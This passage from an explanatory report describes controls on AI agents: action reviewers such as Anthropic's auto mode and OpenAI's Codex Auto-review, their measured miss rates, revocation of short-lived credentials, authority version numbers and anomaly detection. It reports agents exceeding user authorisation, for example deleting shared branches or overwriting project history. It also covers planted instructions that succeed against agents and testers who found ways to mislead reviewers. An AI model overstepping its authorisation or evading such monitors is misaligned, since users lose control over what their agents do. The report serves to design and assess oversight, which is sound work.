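3. Everything else, including shell commands (typed instructions to the operating system) and web requests, goes to a *classifier*, a model that decides whether to allow or block the action. The classifier starts with a fast filter, which gives a one-word answer and errs towards blocking.
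4. If the filter flags the action, the same model examines the same material again and reasons about it before deciding.
5. If the answer is still to block, the agent receives the reason and looks for a safer way to continue. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, a person takes over the decision.

Splitting the classifier in two saves computing time and reduces false alarms. On 10,000 real tool calls by Anthropic's employees, the fast filter alone had a false-positive rate of 8.5 per cent. The slower check lowered the rate to 0.4 per cent, reducing wrong blocks from roughly 850 to 40. Because the slower check looks only at flagged actions, it can overturn blocks but not add them. On a set of real actions that had gone beyond what the user wanted, it raised the false-negative rate from 6.6 to 17 per cent.

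The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations or the text that tools return. This prevents the agent from arguing for its own action and keeps hostile text in a web page away from the classifier, but it also withholds useful facts. If a user writes "cancel my job" and the agent cancels job 4812, the classifier cannot determine whether the agent looked up the number or guessed it.

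According to Anthropic's documentation, a user who wants to override a block must by default name both the action and the detail that makes it dangerous, such as the branch whose history the agent would overwrite. The approval then covers one action unless the user says otherwise. Users can also forbid an action in conversation, for example by writing "don't push". However, the classifier rereads the conversation for each check, so the prohibition is lost if Claude Code shortens the conversation and drops that message. Anthropic recommends a fixed rule for anything that needs a guarantee.

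In August 2026, Anthropic made auto mode the default for new Claude Code sessions on its individual and team plans, and in October it announced the same change for most Claude apps. By late November, Anthropic's documentation listed auto mode as the default for interactive sessions in the terminal and the VS Code editor on every plan. By then, the default classifier had changed from Claude Sonnet 4.6 to Sonnet 5. Anthropic's servers could also review actions as part of the agent's own model requests, and if a server returned no verdict on an action, Claude Code denied it.

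Another change affects agents that run unattended. In the original design, repeated blocks ended such a run. According to the November documentation, the blocked action now fails but the agent keeps working. This prevents a few false alarms from ending an overnight run, but it also lets an agent continue after a series of correct blocks.

### Codex Auto-review

OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, works inside a *sandbox*, a restricted environment that limits which files the agent can change and whether it can reach the network. Actions inside the sandbox need no approval. OpenAI's *Auto-review* describes what happens when the agent wants to do something outside it:

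1. The agent requests approval for a specific action.
2. A separate reviewer agent receives the request with a condensed record of the session, including the user's messages, the agent's visible updates, and relevant tool calls and their results. It can look up missing facts but not change anything.
3. The reviewer approves or denies the action and gives a reason.
4. After a denial, Codex instructs the agent not to pursue the same result by another route. The agent must find a materially safer alternative or ask the user.
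5. Codex interrupts the agent after three denials in a row, or ten among the last 50 reviews in the same turn.

A user who disagrees with a denial can approve that exact action for one retry. The reviewer checks the retry too, and may deny it again if the organisation's policy does not let users override that type of denial.

Trębacz and colleagues illustrate the effect with 10,000 actions from OpenAI's internal use. Of these, 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox and 720 went to the reviewer, which approved 713 and denied seven. After four of the denials the agent found a safer way to continue, and after the other three it stopped and asked the user. Manual approval would have interrupted the user 720 times.

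OpenAI calls these numbers an illustrative snapshot and notes that the ratios depend on the work and on the sandbox's settings. At the same ratios, the accounts-payable agent would generate about 2,070 reviews a day, and about nine of them would end with a question to a person. The snapshot does not show whether the seven denials were right or any of the 713 approvals were wrong.

The two products give their reviewers different information. Codex's reviewer can read what tools returned, which helps it judge whether an action fits the situation but also exposes it to text from outsiders. Anthropic's classifier did worse on the set of overreaching actions when Anthropic gave it the agent's messages and the tool results. The two reviewers use different models and instructions, so this result does not show that OpenAI chose wrongly.

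OpenAI (2026) combines Auto-review with other controls when its own staff use Codex. Fixed rules allow common harmless commands and can block dangerous ones, and a network policy lists permitted destinations. Auto-review handles actions that these rules don't settle, approving low-risk ones and riskier ones that the user has sufficiently authorised. Codex also logs approval decisions, so security staff can later compare an unusual action with the user's original request.

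The reviewer that Trębacz and colleagues tested in April ran on GPT-5.4 Thinking, set to use little reasoning. OpenAI released a new version of Auto-review shortly before Anthropic's August article, so the April results may no longer apply to the product.

### Error rates and test sets

Published false-negative rates for these reviewers range from less than 1 per cent to 81 per cent, depending largely on which actions the researchers tested.

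| Test set | Size | Acceptable actions blocked | Unacceptable actions allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Auto mode: ordinary tool calls by staff (Anthropic) | 10,000 | 0.4% | – |
| Auto mode: real actions that exceeded the user's wishes (Anthropic) | 52 | – | 17% |
| Auto mode: synthetic attempts to leak data (Anthropic) | 1,000 | – | 5.7% |
| Auto mode: dangerous commands from the tester study (Anthropic) | 1,053 | – | 11% |
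| Auto-review: synthetic cases of overreach (Trębacz and colleagues) | Not published | – | 9.7% |
| Auto-review: synthetic planted instructions (Trębacz and colleagues) | Not published | – | 0.7% |
| Auto mode: deliberately ambiguous tasks | 253 | 19.8% | 81.0% |

OpenAI reports *recall*, the share of unacceptable actions that the reviewer denies, so its 90.3 per cent on overreach means a false-negative rate of 9.7 per cent. Its recall on planted instructions is 99.3 per cent, a false-negative rate of 0.7 per cent, but this covers only instructions to run outside code, steal secrets or upload data. Including destructive deletions and data tampering lowers recall to 90.2 per cent. Trębacz and colleagues consider many of the additional misses too minor to need blocking.

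The last row comes from *Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026), which tested auto mode on requests much like "clean up my branches". The 128 prompts were requests to delete branches, cancel jobs on a shared computer cluster, restart services or delete stored files. For each prompt, a fixed policy determined which items the user had authorised the agent to touch, and the test environment also contained similar items that the agent had to leave alone. The prompts varied in how precisely they named the target, how many items matched and how much was at stake.

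Claude Sonnet 4.6 carried out the tasks in isolated test environments and attempted 253 actions that changed something, of which 142 exceeded the user's authorisation. Auto mode allowed 115 of these 142 unauthorised actions and blocked 22 of the 111 authorised ones. In the branch tasks, it allowed 17 of 22 unauthorised actions.

Many of the misses never reached the classifier. Let *u* be the share of unauthorised actions that skip review, and *m* the share of reviewed ones that the classifier wrongly allows. The false-negative rate for the whole system is then

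u + (1 − u)m.

In this test, 51 of the 142 unauthorised actions were file edits that auto mode lets through without review, so *u* was 0.359. The classifier allowed 64 of the other 91, so *m* was 0.703. Together these give a false-negative rate of 0.81. A better classifier could reduce only *m*, so even a perfect one would have left the rate at 0.36.

The classifier's own miss rate of 70.3 per cent is still far above Anthropic's 17 per cent, but the two test sets contained different actions. Suppose a reviewer misses 10 per cent of plainly excessive actions and 70 per cent of those where it is unclear how far the user's consent extends. It will miss about 17 per cent of a set with 88 per cent plain cases and 12 per cent unclear ones, but 70 per cent of a set made up entirely of unclear cases. The 10 per cent and the mixture are invented, but they show how both results could be correct.

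The two sources also describe the same kind of failure. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had recognised the danger but mistaken something the user said for permission. For example, a request to "clean up the PR" (tidy a proposed code change) does not authorise the agent to overwrite the project's history. Ji and colleagues built their whole test around the limits of what a user has authorised, and they say their rates are not comparable with Anthropic's 17 per cent.

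Both figures have wide margins of error. Anthropic's is based on 52 actions, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 8 to 30 per cent. Ji and colleagues tested one agent model, ran each prompt once and used another model to label the actions. A human checker agreed with 44 of 50 labels, and correcting the other six would barely have changed the result. More importantly, Anthropic has since replaced the default classifier model.

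On the ambiguous tasks, the classifier also raised many more false alarms when the task involved a high-impact system, such as one that serves customers. The false-positive rate rose from 9.2 to 34.8 per cent, while the false-negative rate fell from 88.1 to 74.7 per cent. The classifier became more cautious but not much better at telling authorised targets from unauthorised ones. Overall, the agent completed 32.8 per cent of the tasks safely with auto mode and 29.7 per cent with no reviewer.

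Nobody in this test answered the prompts by hand, so it doesn't show whether a person would have done better. But its results mean that a company whose staff give agents short, vague instructions should not expect the 17 per cent from Anthropic's test. The company can estimate its own rate by collecting real requests from its staff, marking which actions each one permits, and running the reviewer on them.

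### Gaps in coverage

Both products save time by leaving many actions unreviewed. Auto mode skips most edits in the working directory, and Auto-review skips everything the sandbox allows. This is reasonable when the skipped actions are easy to undo, but Ji and colleagues point out that it is less reasonable when files in the project directory control a live system, because a change may take effect before anyone inspects it. The company therefore has to decide which files and operations are harmless in its own systems. If the accounts-payable agent kept its payment queue in an ordinary file, an edit to that file would need the same review as a payment.

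Deliberate attacks also cause misses. Trębacz and colleagues report that testers found ways to mislead Auto-review. They warn against treating it as a security guarantee and do not expect it to stop a model that strategically hides its intentions. Anthropic hired Apollo Research, an AI safety company, to attack auto mode with synthetic cases, and then improved the classifier, mainly by giving it more information about the environment it protects. Its false-negative rate on these cases fell from 12 to 7 per cent.

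A reviewer can also be one safeguard among several. In a test that Anthropic commissioned from Trajectory Labs, planted instructions succeeded in 19.03 per cent of attempts against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol with full access and in 5.83 per cent with Auto-review. None of the 720 attempts succeeded against Claude models in auto mode. Even without auto mode, the average success rate against Anthropic's latest models was 0.09 per cent, so nearly all of the resistance came from the models themselves. The test used a shared browser connection and left out the safeguards in each company's own browser product.

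Some commands have effects that are not visible in their text, so Wu and colleagues' system, Caper, runs each command before deciding whether to allow it. Caper saves a copy of the agent's working environment, runs the command in the environment with the network switched off, and gives a reviewing model a short report of what changed. If the reviewer approves, Caper keeps the result. Otherwise it restores the saved copy and tells the agent why. Caper allowed fewer harmful outcomes than six existing systems on both of the researchers' benchmarks. In one benchmark, each dangerous task had a harmless counterpart with the same request and command, and Caper wrongly blocked 1 per cent of these harmless tasks.

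This works for changes to files, but restoring a saved copy can't undo a bank transfer. The invented company could get some of the benefit by having the agent queue payments. A reviewer could then check the actual recipients and amounts before a separate program released the money.

### Where a person's attention is worth its cost

A simple calculation helps to decide which actions a person should check after the model has approved them. Let *p* be the probability that such an action is harmful, *L* the loss if it is, *g* the share of harmful actions the person would catch, and *c* the cost of the person's time. The extra check is worthwhile when

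p × g × L > c.

Suppose the check costs $1 and one approved action in 1,000 is harmful. In the tester study, people caught six of the 116 dangerous commands that auto mode missed, so *g* was about 0.05. At that rate, the check is worth $1 only if the loss from a harmful action would exceed about $19,000. If the person saw so few requests that *g* rose to 0.5, the threshold would fall to $2,000. Sending people fewer decisions can therefore make each check more valuable.

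The tester study did not measure whether people do better when they see only a few important requests. The case for having people review those requests is based on the decline over long sessions, users' willingness to reject plans, and the kind of mistake the classifier makes. When it is unclear whether "my branches" includes the shared ones, the programmer can clarify in one sentence. Anthropic still recommends that users review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves.

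According to @IT's *まだPRで疲弊してるの？*, a Japanese trade article, the team that develops Claude Code uses a model to classify every proposed code change by risk. Low-risk changes need no human approval once they pass automated checks, medium-risk changes need one approval and high-risk changes need two. A second classifier can add a human reviewer when the risk level alone would not require one. Between June and September 2026, the number of accepted changes more than doubled, while the share that the team had to reverse fell by more than 40 per cent. These are Anthropic's own figures, and they reflect many checks besides the human approvals. The team can also withdraw a faulty change quickly, which a company cannot do with a payment.

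For the accounts-payable agent, fixed rules should continue to block payments above $10,000 and changes to bank details. A model can check every remaining payment against the manager's instructions at little cost per call. Under the assumptions above, no single payment below the limit would justify spending a dollar on review by a tired person, but the morning plan covers 2,880 payments, so the head of accounts payable should approve it. The head should also approve any exception to the rules and answer the few questions that the model cannot settle.

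## Short-lived credentials and revocation

The head of accounts payable approves the day's payment plan at 9 am, and the agent starts paying. At 9.20 a supplier reports that someone is sending forged invoices in its name. The head withdraws the approval, but the agent can keep paying for as long as the finance system accepts its credential.

A *short-lived credential* expires after minutes or hours. *Revocation* means withdrawing a credential or permission before it would have expired.

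### Access for one task

With *just-in-time access*, an agent has no credential for an operation until a task requires one. In the invented company, the morning's payments could work like this:

1. The agent asks the issuer, the program that hands out credentials, for authority to pay the invoices in today's plan.
2. The issuer checks that the head of accounts payable has approved the plan and that the agent's register entry includes payments.
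3. The issuer creates a token that names the agent, the plan and the total amount, and that expires at 10 am.
4. The finance system accepts the token for those payments and nothing else.
5. If some invoices are still unpaid at 10 am, the agent has to ask again.

*Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (Shajari, 2026) summarises the OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications, a list of security risks that recommends short-lived or just-in-time privileges. Such privileges would have prevented the leftover permission in the accounts-payable agent's account. If the developers had received the right to change bank details for one afternoon of testing, it would have expired that evening without anyone having to find it. Just-in-time access also suits the year-end accruals, because the agent can request that permission in January and do without it for the rest of the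 year.

An agent can have a standing permission even if its credentials are short-lived. For example, if the issuer grants a token for changing bank details whenever the agent requests one, the agent can change those details at any time. An access review therefore has to cover the credentials each agent may request as well as those it currently holds.

A person or program also has to decide how narrow each token should be. Zhou and Zhang describe a system that selects a token's permissions by comparing the meaning of the permissions with the task description. This selection may depend on a model, and it can be wrong. In another system they describe, a separate program holds the credential and the agent never receives it. The program checks that the user has approved a precisely described operation, then carries out that operation itself.

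### What the issuer checks at renewal

An agent that uses one-hour tokens must renew them 24 times a day, and each renewal can serve as a small automatic review. Microsoft's *Continuous access evaluation* describes token renewal as an opportunity to re-evaluate access, for instance by refusing a new token to a disabled account.

How much short-lived credentials achieve depends on what the issuer checks before renewing them. If it checks only that the account is active and the agent's key is genuine, it will renew a wrong permission every hour for as long as the account stays active. For the payment run, the issuer should also check whether the approval still stands, which invoices remain unpaid, how much of the total is left, and whether the agent is still the version the company approved.

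A program can answer these questions from the company's records. People could not keep up, since 50 agents with one-hour tokens would produce 1,200 renewals a day.

### How long the agent keeps going

A service can usually verify a signed token without contacting the issuer, by checking the signature and the expiry time. This is fast, but the service does not learn that anyone has revoked the token. Let D be the time until someone notices that the agent should stop, S the time until the issuer receives that information, and R the life the token has left at that moment. The agent then stops after

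T = D + S + R.

Suppose the head of accounts payable tells the issuer at 9.22 not to renew the token. The token is still valid for 38 minutes, long enough for the agent to make 760 more calls. At ten calls per invoice, the agent can pay another 76 invoices.

A revocation can come at any point in a token's life, so R averages half the token's lifetime. With a one-hour token that nobody rechecks, the agent can make up to 1,200 calls after revocation, or 600 on average.

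| Arrangement | Further calls, at most | Further calls, on average | Requests to the issuer per agent per day | Agents stopped by a 10-minute outage of the issuer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 28-hour token | 33,600 | 16,800 | About 1 | 0.6% |
| One-hour token | 1,200 | 600 | 24 | 17% |
| Five-minute token | 100 | 50 | 288 | All |
| Check on every call | 0 | 0 | 28,800 | All |

The table counts calls from the moment the issuer learns of the problem, so it leaves out D and S. If nobody notices the problem for a day, the agent makes 28,800 calls before the token's lifetime matters. Replacing a one-hour token with a five-minute one would then reduce the average total by only 2 per cent. A company that takes days to notice misuse should improve detection before it shortens token lifetimes further.

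The outage figures assume that each agent renews its token at the last moment. If agents instead renew a one-hour token halfway through, it always has at least 30 minutes left when an outage starts, so a 10-minute outage stops no agents. But early renewal also lets an agent that should be stopped keep working for longer. Its token has an average of 45 minutes left instead of 30, so the average number of further calls rises from 600 to 900.

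A time limit also allows a fast agent more calls than a slow one. In five minutes the accounts-payable agent makes 100 calls, while an agent that makes ten calls a day will probably make none. *The Bureaucracy of Speed*, which Shajari cites, instead limits unauthorised operations by counting executions. A token valid for 50 calls or one hour, whichever comes first, would stop the accounts-payable agent after two and a half minutes unless the issuer renewed it.

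### Load and outages

If 1,000 agents worked at the accounts-payable agent's pace, five-minute tokens would produce about three renewals a second, and checking every call would produce 333 checks a second. The policy system that Mohsenzadegan and colleagues tested could handle even the higher load. Outages are the harder problem because, if every call needs a check, all the agents stop when the checking service fails. Microsoft tried shorter token lifetimes and found that they made its services less reliable and more annoying to use without eliminating the risk.

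A company that already sends every call through a decision point has accepted most of this outage risk. It can add a list of revoked agents to the data the decision point uses, so that the decision point blocks their calls even if their credentials haven't expired. Expiry still matters for outside services that verify tokens on their own.

The enforcement point could also keep a local copy of the revocation list and use it during short outages. Shajari proposes a maximum age for such copies, after which the enforcement point must refuse the action or obtain a new authorisation. If the maximum age is five minutes and the copy is fresh when an outage begins, agents can keep working for almost five minutes. But if someone revokes an agent just after the last update, that agent can still make almost 100 more calls. The company could set a maximum age of an hour for reading price lists and require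 a current revocation check for payments.

The third option is to notify the service whenever someone revokes access. The service can then reject a token before it expires, so the agent loses access after the detection delay plus the time the message takes to arrive. This needs far fewer messages than a check on every call, and agents with valid tokens can keep working if the sender fails. But revocations don't get through during the outage, so the service goes on accepting revoked tokens until they expire.

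### Shared Signals and CAEP

The *Shared Signals Framework* is a standard for sending such messages between organisations and products. The OpenID Foundation, a standards body for digital identity, approved the final version in September 2025, together with the *Continuous Access Evaluation Profile* (CAEP), which defines the messages about access. The work took more than six years, according to Tulshibagwale (2025), an editor of the standard who works at the identity company SGNL.

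A transmitter, such as the company's identity system, sends messages to a receiver, such as the finance system. They first agree on the types of event, the accounts concerned and the method of delivery. *Shared Signals Framework*, an earlier draft (Tulshibagwale, 2023), includes two delivery methods. The transmitter can push each message as the event happens, or the receiver can poll for new ones. Polling once a minute would add a delay of up to a minute, long enough for the accounts-payable agent to make 20 calls.

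The framework also lets receivers verify that a stream works. Without this check, they could not tell a broken connection from a period with no revocations.

Cappalli and Tulshibagwale (2025), in *OpenID Continuous Access Evaluation Profile 1.0*, define eight types of event:

- a revoked session;
- a change to the information in a token;
- a new, changed or withdrawn credential;
- a stronger or weaker method of login;
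- a change in whether a device complies with policy;
- a new session;
- a session that the transmitter has observed in use;
- a change in risk level.

For the forged invoices, the company would send a "session revoked" message. If it only wanted to lower the agent's payment limit, and the limit was part of the token, it could send the new value in a "token claims change" message and let the agent continue.

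Messages can include the time of the event as well as the time of issue, so a receiver can measure part of the delay. In one of the specification's examples, the two times are 168 seconds apart. The numbers are only illustrative, but the accounts-payable agent would make 56 calls in that time.

Two products that support CAEP may not support the same events. The OpenID Foundation's *CAEP Interoperability Profile* (2026) describes use cases for revoked sessions, changed credentials and device compliance, but does not require products to support all of them. A company that wants its finance system to react to a change in an agent's risk level should therefore ask the vendor whether the product supports that event.

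### Microsoft's continuous access evaluation

Microsoft built its own service on CAEP. Its identity system, Entra ID, and services such as Exchange Online send each other security events instead of waiting for tokens to expire. Insinuator's *Token Theft in Microsoft Entra ID* (2026) dates the service's public preview to October 2020 and its general availability to January 2022.

When an administrator revokes a user's access, Entra ID notifies the service. The next time the user's program presents its token, the service rejects it and returns a message called a claim challenge. A program that can handle this message discards its stored token and goes back to Entra ID, which re-evaluates the user's access.

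The delay depends on what changed. Microsoft enforces changes of network location immediately but warns that it may take up to 15 minutes to respond to critical events, such as a disabled account or a changed password. The accounts-payable agent makes 300 calls in that time. Changes to access policies or group membership can take up to a day, although Microsoft has reduced this to two hours for some policy updates. An administrator who removes an account from a group should therefore also revoke its sessions, as Microsoft recommends when a change must apply immediately.

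Programs that support continuous evaluation receive tokens that last up to 28 hours. Microsoft argues that this makes applications more stable without weakening security, because events now trigger revocation. Office 365 for IT Pros' *Entra ID Continuous Access Evaluation and Microsoft 365* (2026) warns that the longer lifetimes "aren't necessarily good".

A simple calculation shows how much depends on reliable delivery. Suppose a revocation message takes the full 15 minutes, and a proportion f of messages never arrive. An agent with a 28-hour token whose message is lost continues for 14 hours (840 minutes) on average. The average wait in minutes is

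15(1 − f) + 840f.

With an ordinary one-hour token and no revocation messages, the average wait is 30 minutes. The two average waits are equal when f is about 0.018, so the one-hour token stops agents sooner on average if more than about 2 per cent of messages are lost. Companies that can choose should combine revocation messages with short tokens, so that a lost message delays the cutoff by minutes instead of a day.

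### Which signals cover agents

None of these mechanisms has an event for a change in an agent's model, tools or task, but some can still stop an agent.

| Mechanism | Accounts covered | Limits for agents |
|---|---|---|
| CAEP 1.0 | "Human or robotic users", devices, sessions and applications | Sender and receiver must both support the event |
| Microsoft's evaluation of users | Employees' accounts, but not guests' | May help if an agent uses an employee's login in a supported program |
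| Microsoft's evaluation of service principals | Applications' own accounts | Depends on the client software, the service and the licence |

An agent may run under a *service principal*, an account that belongs to an application instead of a person. According to Collab365's *Risky Entra apps can lose access tokens within minutes* (2026), a service principal that is disabled, deleted or high-risk can lose access within minutes to Microsoft Graph, the interface through which programs reach data in Microsoft 365. This happens only if the agent's software has declared that it can handle early refusals. Otherwise, its token normally remains valid for 60 to 90 minutes.

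This would stop the accounts-payable agent from paying suppliers only if the finance system also received and acted on the signals. Microsoft's general documentation lists only events about users, so a company that creates its agents' accounts in Entra Agent ID shouldn't assume the same delays apply to agents.

The easiest way for an administrator to measure the revocation delay is to have a test agent make a harmless call every three seconds, revoke its access, and count the calls that still succeed. If 40 succeed, the delay is about two minutes. The company should repeat the test for each system the agent uses, and once more with the message stream switched off.

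### Delegation and shared limits

When an agent delegates work, the credentials of the agents that receive it need time limits too. Suppose the accounts-payable agent's token expires at 10 am, and at 9.59 the agent obtains a one-hour token for a helper agent. The helper can keep working until 10.59, and if it obtains a token for another helper just before then, the authority lasts almost until noon. The issuer can prevent this by never letting a delegated token outlast the one it came from. Zhou and Zhang describe cryptographically protected tokens that let an agent narrow the permissions it passes on but not widen them.

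Revocation must reach helper agents too, but withdrawing all their access may be excessive. Suppose a currency-conversion agent serves both accounts payable and treasury. If accounts payable withdraws its delegation, the agent should still work for treasury. Zhou and Zhang describe VERA, a system that records who delegated authority to whom and lets a shared agent keep its access as long as at least one independent chain of authority remains valid.

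Short credential lifetimes do not enforce limits that agents share. In Zhou and Zhang's example, two purchasing agents should buy only one item between them, but both could buy one within seconds, before either credential expired. As with the daily payment total, the first agent has to reserve the item in a shared record before buying it.

If the first agent's credential expires before it sends the order, the system should release the reservation so that the second agent can buy the item. If the first agent sent the order before its credential expired, releasing the reservation could lead to two purchases. The record therefore has to show which agent reserved the item and whether it sent the order.

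### Requests already sent

Revoking a credential stops its future use. The effect on a payment already under way depends on how far the payment has progressed.

| Payment when the revocation arrives | Effect of revoking the agent's credential | What the company still has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Not yet requested | Blocks the payment | Nothing |
| Approved and waiting in the company's queue | None, unless the releasing program checks again | Recheck before release |
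| Sent to the bank, no reply yet | Blocks a second attempt | Ask the bank what happened |
| Completed | None | Try to recover the money |

Zhou and Zhang use a timeout to illustrate the third row. An agent sends a purchase request and receives no answer, and the user then revokes the agent's authority. Revocation stops the agent from trying again, but the seller may already have accepted the first request. Even a seller that recognises repeated requests may not report whether the original one succeeded, so the company has to ask about it.

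Revoking an agent's access to a supplier database stops it from reading more data, but copies it has already stored need separate controls. If the agent has sent the data to another firm, revocation cannot recall it.

The company can do most about the second row of the table, because the payment has not left its own systems. The OWASP list describes such a case, Workflow Authorization Drift, in which a procurement agent obtains authorisation for a purchase, the company then lowers the user's spending limit, and the agent completes the purchase with the earlier token.

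### Shajari's version numbers for authority

To catch such outdated approvals, Shajari, an independent researcher, proposes Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization (ACCA). It ties an agent's current authority to the evidence that justifies it and gives each state of that authority a version number.

A piece of evidence counts only if it is both valid and applicable to the present situation. Suppose the invented company tested its agent on English invoices and then buys a German subsidiary. The test results are still genuine and up to date, but they don't show how well the agent reads German invoices. In Shajari's notation, the evidence that counts is

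E* = {e : Valid(e, t) and Applicable(e, X)},

where e is a piece of evidence, t the time and X the current state of the agent and its surroundings. This evidence supports claims C, such as "the agent matches invoices reliably". The company's policy P determines how much authority those claims justify. The authority in force is then

A_eff = F(A, X, E*, C, P),

where A is the most that the responsible person has allowed. A_eff can shrink and recover, but it can never exceed A. For German invoices, the policy might require human approval until the agent passes a new test. The company would not have to change the agent or its general permission to schedule payments.

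The version number, which Shajari calls the authority epoch, rises by one whenever A_eff changes, whether the agent's authority has grown or shrunk. If a re-evaluation doesn't change the authority, the number stays the same.

Shajari illustrates the use of this number with a trading agent. The agent receives approval for an order under version 41, and the order waits in a queue. New evidence then reduces the agent's trading limit, and the version becomes 42. A program that relied on the earlier approval would still send the order. In ACCA, the enforcement point compares the two numbers and refuses the order. If the policy permits another attempt, the enforcement point requires a complete new authorisation under version 42.

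The version number does not cover every reason to stop an action. Suppose an agent is allowed to place orders up to $10,000, and an $8,000 order also needs clearance from the compliance department. If the department withdraws the clearance, neither the agent's general authority nor the version number changes. Shajari proposes a second number for such cases but has not implemented it.

### What the trading tests found

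Shajari built a prototype on AI Hedge Fund, an open-source trading project, and tested it with a simulated broker. In one scenario, the market moved from conditions covered by the agent's evaluation to unfamiliar ones. The agent's order limit fell from $10,000 to $1,000, it lost the right to trade in the live market, and the version rose from 1 to 2. When normal conditions returned, the agent regained its authority under version 3.

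In another scenario, the prototype approved an action under version 1 before the agent's authority shrank. When the agent presented the old approval under version 2, the local gateway rejected it without calling the broker. This test did not include the queue from the version 41 and 42 example. As a control, Shajari changed a dashboard's colour theme. This affected neither the agent's authority nor the version number, and an earlier approval still worked.

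Two policies also gave different results from the same evidence. After the market change, the cautious policy set a limit of $1,000 and prohibited live trading, while the more tolerant one set a limit of $5,000 and allowed it. Someone therefore still has to choose the policy, because the evidence alone does not determine how much authority an agent should have.

The prototype passed all 48 tests of the trading scenarios and 25 tests of the general mechanism. These results show that the software does what its designer intended in one simulated trading setting, but not how often it would make the right decision in a real company. Shajari designed the framework, the software and the tests, and has applied for patents on related methods. The tests fed each change directly into the system, so they did not measure how long a real monitor would take to detect one. Shajari also did not compare ACCA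 with a simpler system that uses short-lived tokens and revocation messages.

Comparing two version numbers took less than a tenth of a microsecond, and recalculating an agent's authority took about four. Shajari measured these times in a separate security-operations configuration, without network traffic or storage. In a real system, collecting the evidence and distributing the new version would probably take far longer.

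The prototype uses one version number for all of an agent's authority, which can cause unnecessary work. If the fictional company removed the agent's access to one subsidiary's purchase orders while 500 payments were waiting, all 500 would need new authorisation, including those for other subsidiaries. Separate version numbers for each subsidiary or type of action could avoid this, but Shajari has not built them.

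### Where to check the version

A check helps only if what it confirmed cannot change before the action. Suppose the releasing program confirms that version 42 is current, but the version changes to 43 before the program sends the payment. Checking immediately before sending shortens this gap but does not eliminate it.

Shajari describes stronger arrangements that were not tested in the prototype. If the version number and the payment record are in the same database, the company can check the version and commit the payment in one indivisible step. For a payment that leaves the company, the bank would have to take part, for example by refusing any payment with an outdated version number. Most banks are unlikely to build this for one customer.

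The payment queue suggested earlier for reviewers also avoids much of this problem. Suppliers' invoices often aren't due for weeks, so the releasing program can wait until midnight and recheck the whole day's payments before sending them. If the company discovers a fraud at 3 pm, none of that day's payments has left, whereas with immediate release about 1,800 would already have gone to the bank.

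## Re-authorisation after an anomaly or a change

Revocation can begin only when a person or a program notices that an agent should stop. *Re-authorisation* means deciding again, while the agent is working, whether it may keep its authority. A known change, such as a new model or tool, can prompt this decision. The company can list these changes in advance, and a program can detect them exactly.

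An *anomaly*, a statistical departure from the agent's past behaviour, can also prompt re-authorisation. The anomaly may be harmless. If the accounts-payable agent usually makes 120 payments an hour and suddenly makes 400, the cause could be fraud or a supplier sending three months of invoices at once.

### Changes that a company can list in advance

When the hypothetical company approves its agent, a program can store fingerprints of the agent's model version, instructions, tools and settings. It then compares the running agent with these fingerprints each time the agent renews its token. A new owner or task may not change the software, so the program must also check the staff directory and the register of agents.

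| Change | What may no longer be true | Who or what checks it again |
|---|---|---|
| New model | The old test results describe this agent | Automated tests, and the owner if the results get worse |
| New instructions | The agent interprets its task as before | Automated tests and the owner |
| New or updated tool | The access rules cover everything the tool can do | A developer and the security team |
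| New owner | The owner understands the agent's purpose | The new owner |
| New task | The agent's permissions match its work | The owner, before the agent starts |

Having a person approve every change would be expensive. In the earlier example of daily changes, one change in 26 left a wrong permission. At $200 per review, the company would spend $73,000 a year to find 14 faults, or about $5,200 per fault. If automated tests could clear nine changes in ten, the cost would fall to about $7,300 a year plus the cost of the tests, but the faulty changes would have to be among those the tests sent to a person.

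A fingerprint covers only what the company can see. If another firm hosts the model and updates it under the same name, the fingerprint stays the same. The company can ask for a fixed version, or run the same 200 test invoices every night and watch for a rise in errors. The wording of the output may differ from night to night even when nobody has changed the model.

### From a log to an alert

Anomaly detection is much older than AI agents. In *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, Axelsson (1999) traces it to a report by James P. Anderson, who suggested looking for use at odd times, unusual frequency, unusual volumes of data and unusual patterns of access. Most current systems that use language models to find anomalies in logs follow similar steps, according to the review *LLM4Log* (2026). For an AI agent, the process looks like this:

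1. A program collects the agent's tool calls, with their times, inputs and results.
2. It groups the calls into sessions, such as all the calls for one invoice.
3. It builds a *baseline*, a description of normal behaviour, from past sessions of this agent or of similar ones.
4. It gives each new session a score for how far it departs from the baseline.
5. If the score exceeds a threshold, it raises an alert or restricts the agent.

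One simple score for a call is −log₂ *q*, where *q* is the fraction of times this call has followed the previous one. If the agent reads a purchase order after 98 per cent of invoices, that call scores 0.03. A change of bank details that has followed one invoice in 100,000 scores 16.6.

The scores of single calls then have to be combined into a session score, and averaging them works badly in long sessions. In a ten-call session with nine ordinary calls, the change of bank details raises the average from 0.03 to about 1.7. In a half-hour session of 600 calls, the same change raises the average only to 0.06, which is hard to tell from normal variation. Using the highest score in the session avoids this problem.

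Advani (2026), in *Trajectory Guard*, found the same difficulty with a more elaborate method that averaged numerical representations of an agent's steps. The standard detectors tested on these averages reached an F1 score of at most 0.69. F1 combines recall with *precision*, the share of alerts that are true, and a perfect detector scores 1. Advani's own detector, which processes the steps in order and compares them with the task description, reached 0.92.

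*TraceAegis* (Liu, Ruan and colleagues, 2025) checks the order of an agent's tool calls separately from their meaning. One test agent refers patients to hospital departments. The detector learns from past runs that the agent looks up the patient's symptoms before choosing a department, and it derives conditions for each choice. A run that skips the lookup fails the order check, while a run that sends a patient with foot pain to the ear, nose and throat department passes it but fails the check on meaning. The detector needs only the log of tool calls, so a company can use it without access to the agent's instructions or reasoning.

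### Why nearly all alerts can be false

The invented company now has 1,000 agents, each as busy as the accounts-payable agent. Together they make 28.8 million calls a day. One call in a million is wrong, or about 29 a day. A detector with a recall of 90 per cent and a false-positive rate of 0.1 per cent catches about 26 of them, but it also flags about 28,800 harmless calls. About one alert in 1,100 identifies a wrong call. At five minutes per alert, the company would need about 300 full-time investigators.

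In general, the probability that an alert is true is

P = rp / (rp + f(1 − p)),

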